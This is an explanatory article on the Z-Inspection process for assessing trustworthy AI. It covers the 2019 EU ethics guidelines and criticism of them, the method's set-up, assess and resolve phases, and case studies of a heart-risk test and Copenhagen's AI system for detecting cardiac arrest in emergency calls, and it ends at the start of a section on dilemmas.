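# Z-Inspection: a process for assessing whether an AI system is trustworthy

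## The European guidelines behind the method, and how the 2021 paper came about

Z-Inspection is a voluntary process for judging whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system is trustworthy. A team of computer scientists, ethicists, lawyers, and specialists in the system's field of use, such as cardiologists, examines one system in the setting where people use it. After setting up the assessment, the team looks for problems and then proposes ways to resolve them. It gives a report with recommendations to the use-case owner, the organisation or team responsible for developing or deploying the system. The owner is free to ignore the recommendations. The report is not a certificate and does not replace any legal approval the product needs.

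Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues described the process in *Z-Inspection®* (2021), a paper in an engineering journal. They took their definition of trustworthy AI, and most of the terms used in an assessment, from guidelines by an expert group that the European Commission had appointed.

### The 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members from industry, universities, politics and civil society. It published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) lists three components of trustworthy AI. The system is lawful, ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment, because even a well-meant system can cause accidental harm. Each component is "necessary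 but not sufficient", as quoted in The IT Law Wiki. A hospital program that breaks no law and makes few errors would still fall short if it served some patients worse than others without good reason.

The expert group's notion of trustworthiness covers the software, the people who operate it, the companies behind it, and the infrastructure and standards around it, so the same program could be trustworthy in one clinic but not in another. Lawfulness gets the least attention of the three components. The expert group largely left it aside, and *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026), which reports on a diabetes-prediction tool, acknowledges that Z-Inspection does not treat it in detail either.

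The ethical component has four principles, which the group traced to fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy means that people keep the ability to make decisions about their own lives. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical harm. Fairness concerns how benefits and burdens are distributed and whether people can contest decisions. Explicability means that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, why it gave a particular result. The group acknowledged that these principles can conflict, and it asked for "accountable deliberation" rather than offering a formula for resolving the conflicts. Zicari (2024) quotes this passage in slides introducing the method.

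From the principles the group derived seven key requirements, which are closer to something a developer could act on. Each has several sub-requirements.

| Key requirement | In plain terms | Examples of sub-requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions, and someone can supervise the system | Fundamental rights; human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | The system is accurate, withstands attack and has a backup if it fails | Fallback plan; reliability and reproducibility |
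| Privacy and data governance | Personal data stay protected, and the data are good enough for the job | Quality and integrity of data; access to data |
| Transparency | People know that they are dealing with an AI, what it can do and how it reached a result | Traceability; explainability |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | The system does not disadvantage particular groups, and disabled people can use it | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility |
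| Societal and environmental well-being | The system does not harm society, later generations or other living beings | Environmental sustainability; social impact |
| Accountability | Someone answers for the outcomes, and people who suffer harm have a remedy | Auditability; redress |

Some of these leave much undecided even at the third level. Human oversight, for instance, can mean that a person takes part in every decision (human-in-the-loop), watches the system run and can step in (human-on-the-loop), or decides whether and when to use it (human-in-command). Whoever applies the guidelines must decide which of these a given system needs.

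The guidelines came with a list of questions for checking the requirements. Between 26 June and 1 December 2019 the group invited organisations to try the list out, and in July 2020 it presented a revised version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI. Developers and deployers use ALTAI to assess their own systems, and nobody checks their answers. They can complete it on paper or through a web tool that the group's vice-chair and his team built at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics at University College Cork. The European Commission describes the checklist as "dynamic", but Zicari calls it static because it doesn't validate an owner's claims or account for how AI changes over time. Z-Inspection teams use it as an aid, not as a substitute for an assessment.

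### The charge of vagueness

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the expert group, helped to write the guidelines and was one of their harshest critics. Within days of their publication, he responded with an opinion piece in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He described the result as a compromise of which he was not proud, though still "the best in the world on the subject". The excerpts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* include his two main complaints. He called the text "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy. He argued that an untrustworthy company or government with a good, robust AI system will behave unethically more effectively. He concluded that the talk of trustworthy AI was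 really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration.

In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Häggström (2019) also expressed disappointment and worry about ethical whitewashing. He was not a neutral observer, having worked with Metzinger on draft passages that were cut from the final version. In *No red lines*, AlgorithmWatch praised the writing as "refreshingly concrete" and full of examples, but reported that the group had dropped its red lines, meaning uses of AI that it would have ruled out altogether.

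Both descriptions can be right, since a document can be full of vivid examples and still not specify what a developer should measure. In *The unmet promise of trustworthy AI in healthcare*, Bürger, Amann and colleagues (2024) argue more precisely that the guidelines lack an operational definition of trustworthiness, one that specifies the procedures or tests by which somebody could observe it. For example, fairness has more than 20 statistical measures, some of which conflict, and the principle does not specify which of them a hospital should choose or which groups of patients it should compare. They also repeat Metzinger's point that only four of the 52 members of the group that wrote the guidelines were ethicists.

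Zicari concedes that terms such as fairness and well-being are "not anchored to the context" in the guidelines, so a Z-Inspection team decides what each requirement means in each case. For a heart test, fairness may depend on whether the test works as well for women as for men. For a different system, the team would have to ask a different question, and people who know the field are best placed to choose it.

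This seems a reasonable reply to the charge of vagueness, but only within a single case. It does not produce the general definition that Bürger and colleagues want, and two competent teams could settle on different meanings of fairness for the same device. It also does little to address Metzinger's suspicion of industry, since the process is voluntary and, as Zicari states, depends on the owner's good faith. The requirement to look at people and institutions partly answers his point about untrustworthy companies, if the company lets the team do so. Bürger and colleagues name Z-Inspection as one way to use the guidelines rigorously, but warn that less scrupulous actors could claim the credibility of such methods without doing the work. Their endorsement should not count for too much, because Amann has also co-written papers on Z-Inspection.

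### The first case: a test for heart disease

The method began as a project at the Frankfurt Big Data Lab, part of Goethe University Frankfurt. Computer scientists there tried to assess a real AI system against the European guidelines and found that they could judge only its technical side. They lacked the knowledge to assess it medically, and they could not reliably spot the ethical implications of the problems they found. So they brought in doctors, ethicists and other specialists, and then needed a procedure for working together.

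Zicari dates the start of the research to January 2019. But when Zicari and colleagues announced their paper in March 2021, they said the work behind it had taken two and a half years, which would put the start in autumn 2018. Either way, the project began before the guidelines were final, so they were probably less of a fixed starting point than the usual account suggests.

*Z-inspection*, an early online post by the Frankfurt Big Data Lab, identifies the first real case by the web address of the company Cardisio. It lists eleven team members: six from the lab, one each from Intel and IBM, an ethicist from Aalborg University and two heart researchers from the Charité hospital in Berlin. According to Cardisio's *Our AI-based Technology*, the company's test takes four minutes and produces a vectorcardiogram, a three-dimensional analysis of the heart's electrical activity. A program in the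 cloud processes more than 3.2 million data points and returns a report with a risk score. The Z-Inspection assessment ran until August 2020.

The fullest account of the evaluation comes from James Brusseau, a philosopher at Pace University in New York who joined the team. Brusseau (2020), in *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation*, does not name the device because of a nondisclosure agreement, but the description, the dates and the Frankfurt setting all fit Cardisio's. The German manufacturer had invited the evaluation. The device was already in use, though Brusseau does not say what certification it held. Eight to twelve philosophers, AI engineers and medical doctors, most of them northern Europeans, usually attended the online meetings. No employee of the company sat on the team, which protected its independence but left it without the people who knew the device best.

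Trying the device out revealed a problem that a written description might have hidden. The device showed either green or red, but most patients' risk falls somewhere between the two extremes, and the team wondered what a person who saw red was supposed to do. If the test reports possible heart trouble and the patient gives up an active life in response, the diagnosis may restrict that life more than the disease would have. This gave a reason, under the principle of autonomy, to doubt the company's claim that its product improved patients' quality of life. The company added a yellow score for intermediate cases, but Brusseau does not say that the evaluation prompted the change, and he is unsure whether yellow makes the problem better or worse.

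One of the doctors raised the problem of false positives. A test can catch nearly everyone at risk (high sensitivity) and still label many healthy people as ill (low specificity). The team had to ask how much needless anxiety and further testing is acceptable for each patient the device correctly warns, and whether to measure this harm in money, days of life or some other way. A cheap and convenient test also increases demand for follow-up tests, which takes money from other public purposes.

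The training data came from a limited geographical area and did not always record patients' sex or race. This raised a question of fairness, because the device might work less well for groups that were scarce in the data. Brusseau sets out the possible responses as degrees of solidarity. On a strict view, nobody would get the device until the developers had verified it for all groups. On a more flexible view, people could use it as long as the company started collecting the missing data. The team also found that privacy conflicted with accuracy. Deleting each recording after analysis best protects the patient, but the device improves fastest if the company keeps every recording and follows up every patient. Because the algorithm was a black box, neither doctors nor patients could tell who was accountable for a given diagnosis.

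The group nearly failed to agree on a list of these points. It spent hours describing its concerns using one set of ethical principles, started again with another, then switched once more before settling on the European guidelines. One meeting collapsed after Brusseau illustrated Kant's idea of dignity with the execution of prisoners and the call turned into an argument about capital punishment. The group broke the deadlock with a short form, on which each member described every problem in their own words and then picked the principle, requirement and sub-requirement that fitted it best. Brusseau filed the black-box problem under the principle of fairness, the requirement of accountability and the sub-requirement of auditability, and noted a conflict between accuracy and explainability. With everyone's answers in the same format, the group agreed quickly, though Brusseau admits that nuances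 were lost.

The essay is limited as evidence because it is one participant's recollection and covers only the ethical part of a larger technical and legal inspection. It gives no figures on the device's accuracy and does not prove that the assessment made the device safer. Brusseau also makes a modest case for the exercise. He expects manufacturers to fix many such problems anyway, because a device that works for more people sells better, and he thinks an evaluation is valuable for the questions it forces a company to face.

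### The paper and the initiative

The general method appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society*, with 17 authors, including Brusseau. The journal published it online on 17 March 2021 and in print that June, in volume 2, number 2, pages 83 to 97. Zicari and colleagues describe Z-Inspection as, to the best of their knowledge, the first process to assess trustworthy AI in practice. Zicari (2020), in *Z-inspection®*, had made a much narrower claim, that it was the first to combine "a holistic and analytic approach". The method's entry in the catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), *Z-Inspection®*, also makes the broader claim, but the OECD states that it does not vet the tools it lists, so the claim still rests on the authors' word.

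The paper also added two requirements to the guidelines' seven. Assessors should ask whether the ecosystems around an AI system respect the values of "Western Modern democracy", and whether the system helps to avoid a concentration of power. An ecosystem here is the wider setting in which people develop and deploy the system. Both questions are about who is behind a system and who gains from it, which is close to what worried Metzinger. The reference to the West is awkward for a method intended for international use, and Zicari now presents the process as compatible with other ethical frameworks, such as UNESCO's.

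The early post from Frankfurt mentioned building a brand, "Z Inspected", which suggests a seal of approval. A loose network developed instead, which Zicari calls a "non-organized organization". Its members assess systems as volunteers or as part of their research, and accept no money from the systems' owners. In March 2023 more than 60 people attended its first world conference in Venice, according to the Trustworthy AI Lab at Seoul National University. By December 2024 the network had 28 affiliated laboratories and 18 affiliated institutions. The most recent count, in the Interoperable Europe Portal's *Z-Inspection® Initiative*, is more than 100 individual experts and over 80 affiliated institutions and laboratories in 40 countries.

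## How an assessment runs: set-up, assess and resolve

The 2021 paper calls the three phases of an assessment set-up, assess and resolve. The method's developers have restated the steps several times since. Within months, Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021) summarised the process in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* before applying it to a system that listens to emergency calls. After five assessments, Vetter, Amann and colleagues (2023) described it again in *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice*, along with those of their changes that had proved useful in at least one other case. The order of steps below comes from these two papers and Zicari's slides from December 2024.

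### Set-up

The team begins with questions about the assessment itself. Zicari's list includes who requested it and why, whether it is voluntary or mandatory, how the owner will use the results and whether the public will see them. The team also notes which stakeholders it has left out and why, and whether it will return to the system later. The answers affect which experts the team needs and what each side can expect. Vetter and colleagues say the team should also settle at this stage how to treat the owner's intellectual property, which can mean signing a nondisclosure agreement or accepting limits on what the team may publish.

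The team checks legal admissibility before going further. Zicari's slides list this condition without defining it, but it presumably means that the inspection can lawfully go ahead. The check does not determine whether the AI system obeys the law, which the healthcare paper leaves open for the system it examines.

The team must also be free of conflicts of interest. In their early post from Frankfurt, Zicari and colleagues made this a go/no-go rule. The inspection could not proceed if an assessor had a conflict of interest with the organisation under examination, or if the team had not assessed its own potential bias. If the conflict was with the vendor of a tool used in the inspection, the work could continue with restrictions on that tool. The rule is less strict than it sounds, because Zicari and colleagues don't specify in the post how much bias is too much or name an outsider to judge.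 Their healthcare paper keeps the initial check and adds that the team must record any conflict that comes to light during the work and inform whoever asked for the inspection.

Vetter and colleagues later added a policy for systems built wholly or partly by an outside supplier. The supplier stays off the team, and the system's owner declares that it has no ties to the supplier that could create a conflict of interest. In some cases the owner also relays all questions and answers, so the assessors and the supplier have no direct contact. The policy was largely a response to one assessment of a product already on sale, whose makers had a commercial interest in the outcome.

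The team has a lead, who coordinates the work, and a rapporteur, who writes the minutes and organises the information. The other members are experts in the system's field of use, machine learning specialists, lawyers, ethicists and representatives of the end users. Vetter and colleagues also want representatives of the people whom the system affects, since they are often not the people who operate it, as with patients whose scans are read by a program that a radiologist uses. Zicari recommends several domain experts with different viewpoints. The ethicists mostly advise the others, though someone with practical experience of the field, such as a medical ethicist, can lead the search for ethical conflicts. Everyone has to learn the process and the European framework first. Vetter and colleagues advise against adding members late unless the work reveals a gap in the team's knowledge, because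 newcomers can unbalance the team.

The last task in this phase is to set the boundaries of the assessment. The team has to choose how much of the surrounding ecosystem to include, because Zicari and colleagues define "ecosystem" broadly enough to cover whole sectors of society and their political and economic context. If the team assessing the heart test had considered only the patient and the doctor, it would have missed the cost of follow-up tests to the public. Zicari acknowledges that this choice involves some of the most important ethical and political judgements. The team states openly what limits it has set.

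The team logs its procedure and what happens in all three phases. A later team can use the log to see how the original team reached its conclusions and reconsider them if the system's surroundings have changed.

### Unpaid assessors and the owner's good faith

The team depends on the owner to request the assessment, hand over the relevant information and act on the advice. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that an owner may have reasons to withhold damaging facts or ignore unwelcome results. The assessors are volunteers with limited time, and the quality and quantity of their contributions vary. Past teams could not find enough qualified people for code reviews, security reviews or red teaming, in which specialists attack a system to find its weak points. They also lacked experts on human behaviour and user interface design, although several of the problems they found involved how people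 respond to an AI's output.

These gaps are serious because technical robustness is one of the process's criteria. A team that cannot inspect the code has to rely on the owner's account of much of what the software does, or on tests run by others.

Vetter and colleagues answer that the process resembles scientific peer review. A group of outside experts from several fields analyses the system and makes non-binding recommendations, while other audits deal with legal compliance and technical standards. Vetter and colleagues consider dedicated tools more suitable for legal compliance, such as capAI, an audit procedure by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues.

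Like a Z-Inspection team, journal reviewers are usually unpaid and generally work from what they are sent. But an editor can reject a paper, whereas a Z-Inspection team has no power to keep a system off the market. Authors also don't review their own papers, while the team that Vetter and colleagues propose as a model includes two representatives of the use-case owner. Vetter and colleagues describe their past cases both as self-assessments conducted with the owners and as "independent third-party assessments", and the first description seems more accurate. Peer review is also a poor safeguard against an author who hides data, so the comparison does little to answer the worry about owners' good faith.

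### From a scenario to a list of issues

The healthcare paper divides the assess phase into four tasks. The team analyses how people use the system, identifies issues, maps them to the European framework and verifies claims. It may go through these tasks several times before it has a final list.

In the assess phase, the assessors first write socio-technical scenarios. A scenario describes the aim of the system, the people involved, what they expect and how they interact, the work process, the technology and the wider setting. The system's owner presents it in a series of workshops, and the assessors ask questions until both sides have the same understanding of what it can and cannot do. Scenarios help the team see the same event from different people's points of view. For instance, a false alarm may take up only a few minutes of a doctor's time but leave a patient worried for several weeks.

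Vetter and colleagues noticed that owners tended to control how their system's effects on people were described, even when they had little experience of its wider effects. The team therefore keeps the owner's information separate from its own and asks for precise statements that it can check. It also asks how the owner defines words such as "fair", and it clarifies technical terms that may mean different things in different disciplines.

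The team organises the answers using Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), a method from safety engineering. A claim is a statement put forward for general acceptance, usually about a property of the system. Evidence, such as test results, field experience, source code analysis or a clinical trial, justifies the claim. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The team breaks large claims into smaller ones that are easier to check.

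Suppose a manufacturer claims that its heart test works equally well for women and men. This claim depends on smaller ones, for example that the developers measured error rates for each sex and that the test group included enough women for a meaningful comparison. A trial at one hospital might supply the evidence, but the manufacturer would still need an argument for why the result should hold at another hospital with older or sicker patients.

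If the manufacturer has no such evidence, the claim becomes an assumption. An assumption may be a risk, and in Zicari's account the team then records it as an issue. The claim may still be true, so an issue is a reason to investigate, not a finding of fault. The team can only use CAE to test claims that somebody has made. If the manufacturer has never said anything about women, the team has to find the gap by thinking through the scenarios.

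Vetter and colleagues report cases in which experts disagreed about what a system could do and peer-reviewed research supported both sides. They advise the team to set out both positions, since the owner may learn something useful about the risks from the disagreement.

The experts describe issues in free text, or open vocabulary, so that a cardiologist, for example, can use the terms of cardiology. At first a mixed sub-team did this work. Later assessments with larger teams split the experts into working groups by background. Each group wrote a preliminary report without consulting the others, which makes it less likely that one confident expert will steer everyone else. Domain experts asked whether the problem was well stated and whether the system's outputs matched what a specialist would decide. Technical experts looked at the size and variety of the data and at how the developers had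 tested the model, while lawyers considered privacy and data protection. The groups then read one another's reports and revised their own.

### Tensions and dilemmas

When an issue involves a conflict between values, the team uses concepts from *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence*, a 2019 report by Jess Whittlestone and colleagues for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity. The report uses "tension" for a conflict that arises when people pursue different values in a particular application of technology. For example, privacy and transparency may conflict in a hospital database even though they don't conflict in the abstract.

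Many assessors have no training in ethics, so the team gives them a catalogue of eight tensions from the report as examples.

| Tension | How it can arise |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and fairness | The model with the fewest errors overall makes more of them for a minority |
| Accuracy and explainability | The best-performing model is one whose reasoning nobody can follow |
| Privacy and transparency | Showing how a system reached a result exposes personal data |
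| Quality of services and privacy | A service improves when it collects more about its users |
| Personalisation and solidarity | Insurance priced for each individual weakens the sharing of risk |
| Convenience and dignity | Automated care saves effort but leaves people feeling like objects |
| Efficiency and safety and sustainability | A quick launch leaves less time for testing |
| Satisfaction of preferences and equality | A product pleases most customers but widens the gap between rich and poor |

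The catalogue is not complete, and Whittlestone and colleagues offer three "lenses" for finding further tensions. The first is winners and losers, where a technology may benefit some groups at the expense of others. The second is short term and long term, where something valuable now may damage other values later. The third is local and global, where a use that is defensible for one person or town can burden everyone else or make a shared problem worse. The lenses can overlap, as in Vetter and colleagues' example of a system that helps a local population for a while but harms the whole population in the long run.

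The team then decides by consensus what kind of conflict it has found. In the definitions Zicari quotes, a true dilemma is a conflict between duties, obligations or values that somebody "would ordinarily have reason to pursue but cannot". A dilemma in practice exists "not inherently, but due to current technological capabilities and constraints", including limits on time and money. A false dilemma has "a third set of options beyond having to choose between two important values".

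For example, a skin-cancer program might make more errors on dark skin. If the developers have too few images of dark skin, accuracy and fairness conflict only in practice, because more data could improve both. If a better program that works well on all skin types already exists, the dilemma is false. The dilemma is true only if no amount of data or engineering could remove the conflict. The category therefore depends on what is technically possible, and a team without the right engineer could easily choose the wrong one.

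### Mapping and verification

By this stage the team has a list of issues, described in the terms of its members' different professions. The team then maps these issues to a closed vocabulary, the fixed terms of the European guidelines. Mapping requires people who described a problem differently to agree on what is at stake, and it helps engineers explain why a technical defect is also an ethical problem. One issue can fall under several terms; in an example from Zicari's slides, low transparency concerns human autonomy and the prevention of harm as well as explicability.

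Vetter and colleagues now concentrate on the seven key requirements when mapping, after finding in practice that the four ethical principles were too coarse and the sub-requirements too numerous. The result still depends strongly on who does the mapping. They consider this a strength, because each profession sees a different side of a problem, but they admit that the team's biases or lack of knowledge could lead it to disregard something important. This dependence on the team is also a drawback if an owner wants to compare the results of two assessments.

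Members from each working group then consolidate the mapped issues into one list, and the team ranks them by relevance to the case. The next step is verification. According to Zicari and colleagues, the team uses the mapping to plan an investigation, then revisits its original list in light of the findings. It may drop an issue because the owner has produced the missing trial, or add one because the trial left out the patients who matter most. Verification tests the owner's claims if the system is already in use, and helps the developers decide what to build if it is still being designed.

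### ALTAI as an aid

ALTAI, the European self-assessment checklist, addresses many of the same issues with far less effort. Vetter and colleagues consider it a good starting point for finding areas that need attention. Because it turns each key requirement into questions, a team can also use it as a prompt during verification.

They do not think ALTAI is enough by itself, partly because it is static and does not validate claims. The healthcare paper also criticizes the European guidelines for not distinguishing between a system still being designed and one in daily use. Vetter and colleagues considered much of ALTAI's robustness section irrelevant because it deals with cyberattacks, and the devices they assessed had no internet connection. They also considered many of the accessibility questions irrelevant, since the users were small groups of similar specialists. They find some of the advice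 too abstract to act on, such as the recommendation that a system should match "the variety of preferences and abilities in society".

The complaint about abstract advice is convincing, but the two examples of irrelevant questions are less so. Cardisio says its heart test uses a program in the cloud, so questions about cyberattacks were relevant unless the device worked differently at the time of the assessment. The point about accessibility holds only if "user" means the person at the screen, because the patients affected by a medical system are a diverse group. One advantage of a checklist is that it includes such questions even when the assessors think they can skip them.

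Vetter and colleagues compared Z-Inspection with several other assessment frameworks and found it the least rigid. It has no explicit list of common pitfalls or required evidence, so people need to know the process well to use it. This flexibility lets a team focus on what matters in each case, but a less experienced team might miss something it would have caught with a list.

### Resolve

In the last phase, the team gives the owner its recommendations. Some cover who should use the system and where. Others propose ways to reduce a risk, or ways for people to get redress if the system harms them. The working groups usually develop these recommendations through discussion.

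Vetter and colleagues found that the kind of dilemma can guide the recommendation. For a true dilemma, the team mainly asks the owner to recognise the conflict and explain openly which trade-off it has chosen and why. For a "dilemma in practice", the team usually recommends technical work, such as collecting more data, validating the model further or giving users a better way to report problems to the developers. If the dilemma is false, the team recommends the option that avoids the conflict.

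This makes the classification important to the owner. Explaining a trade-off is much cheaper than collecting new data, so a company has an incentive to present a practical difficulty as a true dilemma. The team's technical experts are the main defence against this, so their shortage is a further concern. Vetter and colleagues call the question of how to motivate owners to act on the advice "an open area of practical research".

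The phase can also include "ethical maintenance", which means repeatedly checking that a system still meets the requirements it met at launch. New training data or an update to the underlying software can change a model's behaviour, and staff may use its output in ways the engineers did not expect. Medical knowledge also changes, so a diagnosis that was correct by the standards used in training may be out of date.

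In 2020, Boris Düdder and colleagues developed a procedure for this by adapting reliability-centred maintenance, a method for planning the upkeep of machinery. Engineers using that method ask what a machine has to do, how it could fail and what would follow, then choose their inspections accordingly. An AI system could fail by becoming unfair as well as by breaking down.

Zicari and colleagues call such monitoring crucial, but include it only "when required". Vetter and colleagues add that Z-Inspection is not well suited to continuous auditing, and volunteers could hardly check a hospital's software every day. The system's owner would probably do most of the work. Monitoring would at least leave a record of the system's past and present states, which engineers could use when replacing it or shutting it down.

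## A full example: the AI that listens for cardiac arrest in Copenhagen

When somebody's heart stops outside a hospital, the caller is always a bystander. The dispatcher has to recognise the cardiac arrest from the caller's answers and then talk the caller through chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) until the ambulance arrives. Each minute without CPR lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, and after 15 minutes almost nobody survives.

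Dispatchers in Copenhagen failed to recognise about a quarter of these arrests. They got little practice, because arrests make up only about 1% of calls and each of the roughly 65 dispatchers handled 10 to 20 a year. Callers can also mislead them, because some patients gasp for a while after an arrest (agonal breathing) and a layperson may mistake this for normal breathing.

In the healthcare paper, published in July 2021, Zicari and colleagues assessed an AI system that analyses emergency calls and warns the dispatcher of a possible cardiac arrest. Copenhagen's Emergency Medical Services had been using the system since autumn 2020.

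### How the system works

Stig Nikolaj Blomberg, a researcher at the emergency service, led the project and commissioned a Danish start-up, Corti, to build the software. Existing products had failed on poor recordings of distressed people, and in 2018 no Danish language model was readily available. Corti trained its model on recordings from 2014 of calls to the emergency number, 112.

A neural network transcribes the call. Every second, a classifier uses everything the caller and dispatcher have said so far to estimate how likely a cardiac arrest is. If the estimate passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. For example, the estimate rises if the caller confirms that the patient is unconscious, and a mention of blue lips can then be enough to trigger the alert. The system doesn't suggest questions, and it displays nothing when it detects no arrest.

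An earlier version also used background sounds. Passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor resembled agonal breathing and set off false alarms. The developers therefore made the model ignore background noise, even though real agonal breathing is a strong sign of an arrest. They also accepted more false alarms to miss fewer arrests, since Blomberg's team considered a missed arrest much more harmful.

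### The team and the scenario

About 30 people took part in the assess phase and later split into four working groups: ethics, law and healthcare, healthcare, and machine learning. Zicari and colleagues kept Corti out to avoid a conflict of interest. They signed no nondisclosure agreement and had no direct contact with the company, so the model remained a black box to them. However, they received an anonymised dataset from the clinical trial and used it to reproduce the trial's results.

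The team was only partly independent, although Zicari and colleagues call it independent. Blomberg and a colleague, Helle Collatz Christensen, ran the clinical studies of the system and also co-wrote the assessment. The rule on conflicts of interest excluded the company that sold the system but not the people who had specified it.

The socio-technical scenario sorts the people and organisations involved by their distance from the system. The primary actors are in direct contact with it: patients and their families, callers, dispatchers, paramedics and Blomberg's team. The secondary actors develop or introduce the system without using it: Corti and the head of the emergency service, who approved its use. The tertiary actor is the emergency service as part of the regional health system.

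All of them want the patient to live, but their other expectations differ. Callers need instructions they can follow under stress. Dispatchers need correct information to give those instructions, and paramedics need it to prepare before they arrive. Families want to know that nobody, human or machine, made a mistake, and if the patient dies they may look for someone to hold responsible. Corti wants profit and a good reputation, while the health system wants to save more lives and work efficiently.

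Going through a call from these different positions revealed gaps in the design. Callers don't know that an AI is analysing what they say. The designers involved neither callers nor former patients, reasoning that the patient is clinically dead during the call and the caller doesn't care what the dispatcher's screen looks like. Zicari and colleagues recommended involving both groups.

### What the two clinical studies found

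*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) compared the model with the dispatchers on 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 were eligible cardiac arrests. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests and the dispatchers 72.5%. The model was also faster, with a median of 44 seconds against 54. But only 20.9% of its alarms were real arrests (its positive predictive value), compared with 33.0% for the dispatchers. The figure is low mainly because arrests are rare. The model wrongly flagged 2.7% of the other calls, which produced about 2,900 false alarms, while it caught 772 arrests.

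This study used old recordings, so it could not show how dispatchers would respond to an alert. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial that tested this on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. The model flagged a suspected arrest in 5,242 calls, and a computer randomly determined whether the dispatcher would see each alert. After excluding false alarms and some other calls, the researchers analysed 654 confirmed arrests.

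Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). They were no faster with the alert, and they did not give CPR instructions significantly more often. The trial did not measure survival. Blomberg's team told the assessors that measuring it would have required several centres or about eight years.

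The trial did not show that the alert helps, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the alert could have added at most 9.5 points. The rate was so high because the trial included only arrests that the model had detected, which dispatchers usually recognise too. In the 2014 calls, dispatchers recognised 85% of the arrests that the model detected and only 7% of those it missed.

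Even so, Blomberg and colleagues wrote that such a tool needed "further consideration" before clinical use. When they published this in January 2021, the system had already been in routine use for several months. In slides on the case, Zicari notes that a responsible person at the dispatch centre authorised its use, but doesn't say what evidence that person had seen. The assessors concluded that independent experts should be able to examine such a system before deployment. Research on such systems is still sparse. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review from July 2026, includes only three studies on recognising arrests or speeding up the emergency response.

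### From the experts' words to the European terms

The assessors easily found many problems. A joint workshop consolidated the working groups' mapped issues into a list of ten.

| Issue | Concern | Principle | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Whether the dispatcher may reject an alert | Human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| E2 | Who can see callers' and patients' personal data | Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance |
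| E3 | Who should have consented to the trial | Human autonomy | "Fundamental rights" |
| E4 | Training data that may not cover all groups | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| E5 | Harm from false alarms and other errors | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| E6 | Alerts that nobody can interpret | Explicability | Transparency |
| E7 | Cyberattacks | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |
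| E8 | Doubtful benefit | Prevention of harm | Societal and environmental well-being |
| E9 | Too little diversity in the clinical trials | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| E10 | Whether the tool is a medical device, and whether anyone checked its safety | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety |

E1 began as the observation that nobody had decided whether the AI should advise the dispatcher or control the decision. The assessors placed it under the principle of respect for human autonomy, the requirement of human agency and oversight, and the sub-requirement of human agency and autonomy. They asked whether dispatchers should defer to a tool that seems to outperform them, and whether they must justify not following it. The answers matter to dispatchers personally because, according to Zicari's slides, dispatchers are liable if something goes wrong.

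Even the existing instructions to dispatchers are unclear. According to the assessment, a dispatcher who saw an alert had to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Blomberg and colleagues report that dispatchers could ignore the alert, but had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately if they accepted it.

Zicari and colleagues point out that letting dispatchers overrule a more sensitive machine may lead to deaths. If dispatchers in the trial had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased the total number of ambulances sent by 2.7%. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how often another patient would have had to wait, which the trial did not measure. Under E5, the assessors asked for a firm decision on how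 many false alarms to accept, because they had found no justification for the current balance.

In discussing E1, Zicari and colleagues also state that the dispatchers "were not involved in the system design", which contradicts their report elsewhere that dispatchers helped design the alert in several workshops. Both statements could be true if the dispatchers influenced the display but not the model. The assessors don't make this distinction, though, and even suggest that the alert may have failed because dispatchers helped design it. An owner reading this would not know whether to involve dispatchers more or less.

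E4 concerns languages, accents and voice patterns that the training data may not cover well enough. The assessors classified it under the principle of fairness, the requirement "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", and the sub-requirement "avoidance of unfair bias". They had heard in a workshop that the system missed more arrests when callers did not speak Danish or had a heavy dialect. They give no error rates for these groups, and their account of the training data is inconsistent. They describe it as only Danish but also relay a report that Swedish and English speakers were well represented.

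They also called for an analysis of bias by sex, although the 2019 study already contained the counts for a first check. In that study, the model recognised 85% of arrests in men and 83% in women, which is little evidence of bias against female patients. The difference was larger between callers, whose words the model analyses. It recognised 81% of arrests when the caller was a man and 87% when the caller was a woman. These figures don't adjust for other differences between the calls. The study has no figures on language or accent, where a Danish speech model seems most likely to fail.

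The mapping also had problems. The regional ethics committee had waived its review of the trial, and only the dispatchers gave written consent. E3 concerns whether patients needed some protection too, such as consent after the event. The assessors assigned it to "fundamental rights", which is not one of the seven requirements. And none of the ten issues comes under accountability, so an owner who read only the consolidated list would not learn how hard it would be for an injured person to prove who was at fault, a problem Zicari and colleagues discuss at length.

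### Are the eight "true dilemmas" true?

The team also listed nine tensions and classed all but one as true dilemmas.

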